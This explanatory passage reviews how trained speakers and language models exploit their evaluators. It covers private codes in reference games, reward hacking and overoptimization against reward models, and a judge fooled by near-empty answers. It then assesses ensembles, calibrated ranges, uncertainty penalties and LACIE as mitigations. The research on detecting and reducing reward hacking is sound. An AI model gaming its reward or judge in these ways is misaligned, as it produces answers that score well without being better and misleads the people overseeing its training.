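If both listeners understand a message, the average of their accuracies is 1 but the difference is 0. If only the first understands it, the average is 0.5 and the difference is 1. Subtraction therefore rewards messages that only the first listener understands, which averaging discourages.

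Both listeners used the same frozen network, but the second saw altered images, and the speaker's language changed with the type of alteration. At the start of training, the speaker described one picture as "the yellow jacket with a black hood". After training with a second listener that saw blurred images, it said "a hooded jacket", because blurring hid the shape but left the colour visible. When the second listener saw greyscale images, the speaker said "yellow".

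A third speaker saw pictures with one piece of clothing at the top right and another at the bottom left. When the second listener saw only the top-right corner, the speaker learned to mention the item at the bottom left.

These habits came from the combination of listeners. When Singh and colleagues rewarded a speaker for success with the first listener alone, it mentioned both colours and clothing more often when captioning pictures of single garments, but it didn't learn to rely on colour for everyday photographs. With the second, greyscale listener included, the share of everyday-photograph captions containing a colour word rose from 2.7% to 98.8%.

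Singh and colleagues also tried a reward based on how strongly each listener matched the caption to the target, without distractors. With the greyscale listener, the speaker tended to name the same colour for every image, which raised the reward above its starting level but did little to identify the target. The match-score reward could be exploited this way even with two listeners, whereas a reward for picking the right image discouraged it.

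A single message may not suit listeners with different abilities. Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, trained a speaker to work out what each listener understands. The speaker starts with a general model of listeners, updates it after each response from a listener, and chooses the message most likely to produce the right action, with a penalty for length. For example, if a listener goes to the microwave when asked to cool a bottle of wine, the speaker can switch to "walk to the fridge".

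Adapting the speaker to each listener improved communication in a reference game and a navigation task. But it also reduces the pressure on the speaker to use messages that everyone understands. Zhu and colleagues limit this risk by having the speaker choose from a set of candidate messages, so it can't search the whole vocabulary for words that exploit a listener's quirks.

### Checking progress with a held-out listener

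A precaution that takes less computation is to train against one listener and regularly check the speaker with another. White and colleagues (2020) did this, using a validation listener's accuracy to decide when to stop training. Researchers could also run training several times and keep the speaker that gives the held-out listener the highest accuracy.

Testing the speaker with a held-out listener adds little computation. A speaker that sends 1.5 million messages to an ensemble of 30 listeners needs 45 million listener responses. Testing it on 200 games after each of 100 passes through the data needs only 20,000 responses from the held-out listener. If held-out accuracy were 36%, the standard error on 200 games would be about 3 percentage points, so the test would easily distinguish a private code from messages that the listener understands 80% of the time.

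A low score could also mean that the held-out listener is a poor one, so researchers should test it on ordinary captions too. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a similar control with pairs of networks. One network describes a model's internal activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description. In all five standard runs on artificial data, the pair developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false statements.

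Dingeto then replaced the second network with an independently trained one. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it. If the replacement had simply been a weaker network, the true statements should have lost their effect too.

In research on reward models, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues likewise used a separate model to judge the final outputs, because a model not used in training can reveal when the trained model has exploited its reward. But their separate model learned from the same human preference data as the reward models, so it could share some of their errors.

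Stopping early helps only if the speaker was understandable at some point, as when it starts with good English and gradually drifts. The speaker that failed in 2021 started with random tokens from a vocabulary of 51,000, so there may have been no earlier version worth keeping. An ensemble changes the speaker's reward at every step, whereas a held-out listener can only be used to reject the results.

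Choosing the version of a speaker with the highest held-out score from among many is also a form of search, so that score will tend to be too high. White and colleagues therefore used separate evaluation listeners for their final scores. However, adding another listener of the same kind won't reveal an error that all the listeners share.

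## The same failure with reward models and language-model judges

Developers of language models also need a cheap substitute for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a limited number of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Some developers use another language model as the judge instead.

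The roles correspond to those in a reference game. The language model being trained is the speaker, and the reward model or judge is the training listener. People, or a stronger evaluator not used in training, are the held-out listener. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises but the answers get no better, and overoptimization when further training makes the answers worse.

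The closest parallel to the strings of "suppressed" and "Pagan" is a training run with a language-model judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model collapsed into near-empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

A listener divides its probability among several images, but a reward model usually gives each answer a single score. Probabilities appear only when it compares two answers. In the standard model, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

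1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the score. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Researchers can check whether people really prefer the favoured answer in 88% of such pairs, but that is a test of comparisons, and the language model trains on the scores themselves.

The scores also have no upper limit, so a language model can keep increasing its reward as long as it finds answers with higher scores. In a reference game, by contrast, raising the target's probability from 99% to 100% lowers the speaker's loss by only 0.01.

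A single score doesn't show how reliable it is, so calibration for a reward model has to refer to a range around the score. If a calibrated model gives a 90% range for each of 1,000 answers, about 900 of the true scores should fall inside their ranges. An overconfident reward model gives ranges that are too narrow.

An answer can also earn a high reward without any private meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. Any reader can understand the long answer, so the reward model's error is about its quality rather than its meaning.

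GRPO, the training method in this example, compares each answer's score with the group average, which is 9. So it makes the long answer much more likely and the useful one slightly less likely.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

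The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. In both, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data:

- **Choosing the best of n answers:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

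With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves, the optimizer's curse would make the real gain smaller than the apparent one but would never turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or there is another cause as well. One explanation that would fit is that the reward model's errors grow as answers become less like its training data, much as a listener makes its worst errors on nonsense.

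A reward model can be calibrated to have accurate preference probabilities on ordinary pairs of answers and still be just as easy to exploit as before. After the experiments, the researchers applied temperature scaling to pairs of answers, rescaling each small model's scores so that its preference probabilities matched the gold model's more closely. This has no effect on best-of-n, because the same answer still has the highest score, and they expect little or no effect on their reinforcement learning.

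Rescaling the scores would matter if training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but only by changing the weight of the scores relative to the penalty. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it acted like stopping training early, and the gold score at a given distance from the starting model stayed the same. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

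With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should let a model move for a given number of comparisons.

Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization train the language model directly on pairs of ranked answers, so they have no separate listener to calibrate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

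### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

Reward models, like listeners, can disagree even when they learn from the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings and data. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) tried to use such disagreement in Gao and colleagues' set-up. They trained language models against the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these ensembles reduced reward hacking.

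Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. The language model could still exploit superficial features that every reward model in the ensemble overvalued, and errors shared by every model don't show up as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab note in their review of this work that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning from human preferences. Dropout failed in the reference game for a similar reason.

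A more basic problem is that the models may not disagree more when they are wrong. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022) used an ensemble of language reward models to decide which examples people should label next. According to Afrin and Shihab, this worked no better than choosing at random, and the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. If disagreement is just as high for good answers as for bad ones, penalizing it lowers all the scores without changing their order.

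### Reward models with calibrated ranges

To show that better uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation, researchers need to train language models with and without those estimates and score both with an outside evaluator. They also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the models trained with better estimates did better only because they stayed closer to their starting point.

Pan and colleagues have built reward models with calibrated ranges but have not yet reported such a test. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles, such as the values that the true score should fall below 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The gaps between neighbouring quantiles widen as the model's uncertainty increases.

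The researchers then calibrate the ranges on answers that the model did not learn from. For each answer, they find how many neighbouring gaps a range must span to include the answer's actual rating, always using the shortest range with that number of gaps. For new answers, they use the number that is enough for 90% of these answers.

During training, an answer with a wide range would have less influence. Its weight is

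signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal is the real difference in quality between the answers in a group, and the noise is estimated from the width of the answer's range. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, while one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three collections of rated answers. They selected the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges and measured how much of the variation in the ratings the model's scores explained, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

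| Collection | Ordinary reward model, random half | Best rival method | Calibrated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The ranges are therefore good at identifying which scores to trust, although they only slightly outperform the best rival. These figures measure how well the ranges sort answers by reliability, not how often the 90% ranges contain the true score.

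Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments use fixed answers. They leave broader tests during training to future work. The 90% guarantee also assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. Training changes the language model's answers, so the guarantee can fail just when the model starts to exploit its reward. Similarly, a listener's calibration on captions can fail on nonsense.

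### Penalties for uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues did train language models with uncertainty estimates. They strengthened the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model wherever the reward was uncertain. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer m the probability

p(m) ∝ q(m) · exp( r(m) / (β σ²(m)) )

where q is the starting model's probability, r the reward, β the weight of the penalty and σ² the variance of the reward estimate. This is the earlier formula for a penalised speaker with β multiplied by the variance. Suppose that β is 1 and two answers both have a reward of 2. If one reward has a variance of 0.5, that answer's probability is multiplied by about 55 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the other has a variance of 4, its factor is only 1.6.

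The researchers trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with the new penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. They used the average score of ten reward models as the reward and the disagreement among those models as the variance, then evaluated the results with a larger reward model. With the new penalty, 5% of runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% with the ordinary one. The average quality hardly changed (0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one), so the main benefit was fewer bad runs.

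This is direct evidence that an uncertainty penalty can make training safer, but it is less clear that the uncertainty estimates were responsible. The ordinary runs used a fixed-weight penalty, and the main comparison does not include a heavier fixed penalty, which might also have prevented the bad runs.

Six further comparisons used language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of scores for an answer, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The share of bad runs fell in all six, with the largest drop from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 29% to 24%. But because the midpoint counts as the true score, every judge is right on average and its stated uncertainty is exactly correct. The comparisons therefore test whether training can cope with random noise, but not what happens when a judge is confidently wrong.

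Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a related method on simulated robots and in small grid worlds. The grids contained "trap" squares that gave reward but were not the goal. The program divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with disagreement among its value estimates and with disagreement among simulated human raters.

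On the largest grid, the program visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard learning program's roughly 4,290. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with 166. Singha describes the low reward as the intended result of avoiding traps. But a program that never moved would also avoid every trap, and since reaching the goal was worth 10 points, an average of 1.23 is little evidence that the program reached it regularly.

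### Reducing the weight of doubtful updates

Ono and colleagues ask whether an error in the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of its group's average, which is a narrower question than how uncertain the score is. Their training method raises the probability of answers that score above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. An error that puts an answer on the wrong side does the most obvious harm, because training then reinforces a bad answer or discourages a good one.

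The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. An answer's lead over the average, A, is therefore the dot product of w with h − h̄, where h̄ is the group's average features. If the weights change by a total distance of ε, the lead changes by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that could reverse the sign of the lead is

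Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The researchers multiply each answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two answers both score 2 points above average. An answer with fairly typical features, at a distance of 1 from the average, has a Δ of 2 and keeps 75% of its influence. An unusual answer at a distance of 8 has a Δ of 0.25, so its influence is multiplied by −1 and training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

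Ono and colleagues tested this on summaries and on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that an outside model preferred to a human-written reference answer. The ensemble penalty is the kind Coste and colleagues studied, with three reward models.

| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble penalty | Weighting by Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16% | 21% | 6% | 60% |
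| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27% | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 64% | 38% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 38% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 48% | 42% | 47% | 51% |

Ordinary training made both models worse at following instructions, and weighting by Δ prevented this. It also greatly improved the smallest model's summaries. Its leads with the largest Qwen model are small enough to be due to chance. It did not improve the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's summaries, for which a method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, with 78%.

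The new method did more than keep the language model close to its starting point. In the summary task, quality under ordinary training peaked and then fell, and even the peak was below the final quality with the new method. The reward model's accuracy on the language model's current answers stayed around 60% with the new weights, whereas it fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, during ordinary training.

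These results are the strongest evidence that better uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation, but the estimate, Δ, is not a calibrated probability. It measures how small a change to the reward model would be enough to reverse an update. Δ was useful because answers with a larger Δ were more likely to be on the correct side of the average, as judged by the outside model. As with listeners, ranking the doubtful cases correctly seems to matter more than giving them accurate probabilities.

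The result has two limitations. The researchers chose the settings for every method using the outside model's preferences, so a developer would need a similar source of reliable judgements. Quality also collapsed, with or without the new weights, when they set the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model very low.

The ensemble penalty did worse than ordinary training in all four summary tests and better in both instruction tests. The worse results may be partly because its three reward models were smaller, to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones did not help in the test with the smallest Pythia model. Several of the ensemble results come from a single run, so they show that such penalties are unreliable, not that they are generally harmful.

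### Can caution make later exploitation worse?

Keeping a model close to its starting point is a common precaution before training it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using direct preference optimization, with low, medium or high caution. They then trained each copy against an ensemble of three reward models and measured its true quality by its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

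Their measure of damage adds up how far the training score outpaced true quality, each relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1 with low caution, 43.0 with medium and 145.8 with high. The reward models also disagreed more about the answers of the more cautious copies, even though those answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

The evidence for the effect is weak. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. For most of training, the training score was behind true quality, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the low-caution run, the gap reached about minus 3 million, which suggests that dividing by a starting value close to zero distorted the scale.

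The cause is uncertain too. The caution setting also controlled the penalty during the later training, so the effect can't be attributed to the earlier training alone. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the three copies had almost the same entropy before the later training (0.81 to 0.82), and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that more caution should increase entropy.

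### Training a speaker to convey accurate confidence

A simulated listener can also help a speaker become more honest. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained language models to sound confident only when they were likely to be right. Wang and colleagues tried to improve the listener's confidence by changing the listener, whereas LACIE leaves the listener as it is and teaches the speaker to use language that gives an accurate impression.

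The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions and had a speaker model produce ten answers to each. A listener model estimated the probability that it would accept each answer. It was supposed to judge only how confident the speaker sounded, so the researchers told it to ignore its own knowledge and removed the answer itself from the text. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
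2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The speaker learned from pairs of its own answers, and direct preference optimization made the better-ranked answer in each pair more likely. The researchers know the correct answers, and they rank a wrong answer lowest when the listener accepts it, so persuading the listener is not enough to earn a reward. A reference game has no such check for correctness, because the speaker's loss depends only on the listener's response.

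The method improved how well the listener's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. For Mistral-7B, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher acceptance probability than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.54 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Training the same model only to give correct answers raised this probability to 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener. The listener's expected calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

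The gain also appeared with human listeners. Five participants played a trivia game in which they decided whether to accept each of a teammate's answers, which came from Mistral-7B either before or after the training. The researchers excluded questions the participants could already answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Correct answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

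People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many correct ones, so at least some of the signals the speaker had learned were understood by people as well as by its training listener. The speaker hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. It could also be rude, giving "Duh" as its explanation for one correct answer about Pearl Harbor.

The trained model also declined to answer more often. In the automated test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from under 1% to 25%, although these were mostly questions the original model tended to get wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

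The human test was small, and the speaker had little training in which to exploit the listener. It learned from ten sampled answers per question in at most 250 steps, compared with about 47,000 steps for the speaker that abandoned English. With more training, the speaker might still find phrases that signal a correct answer to the simulated listener but mean nothing to a person.
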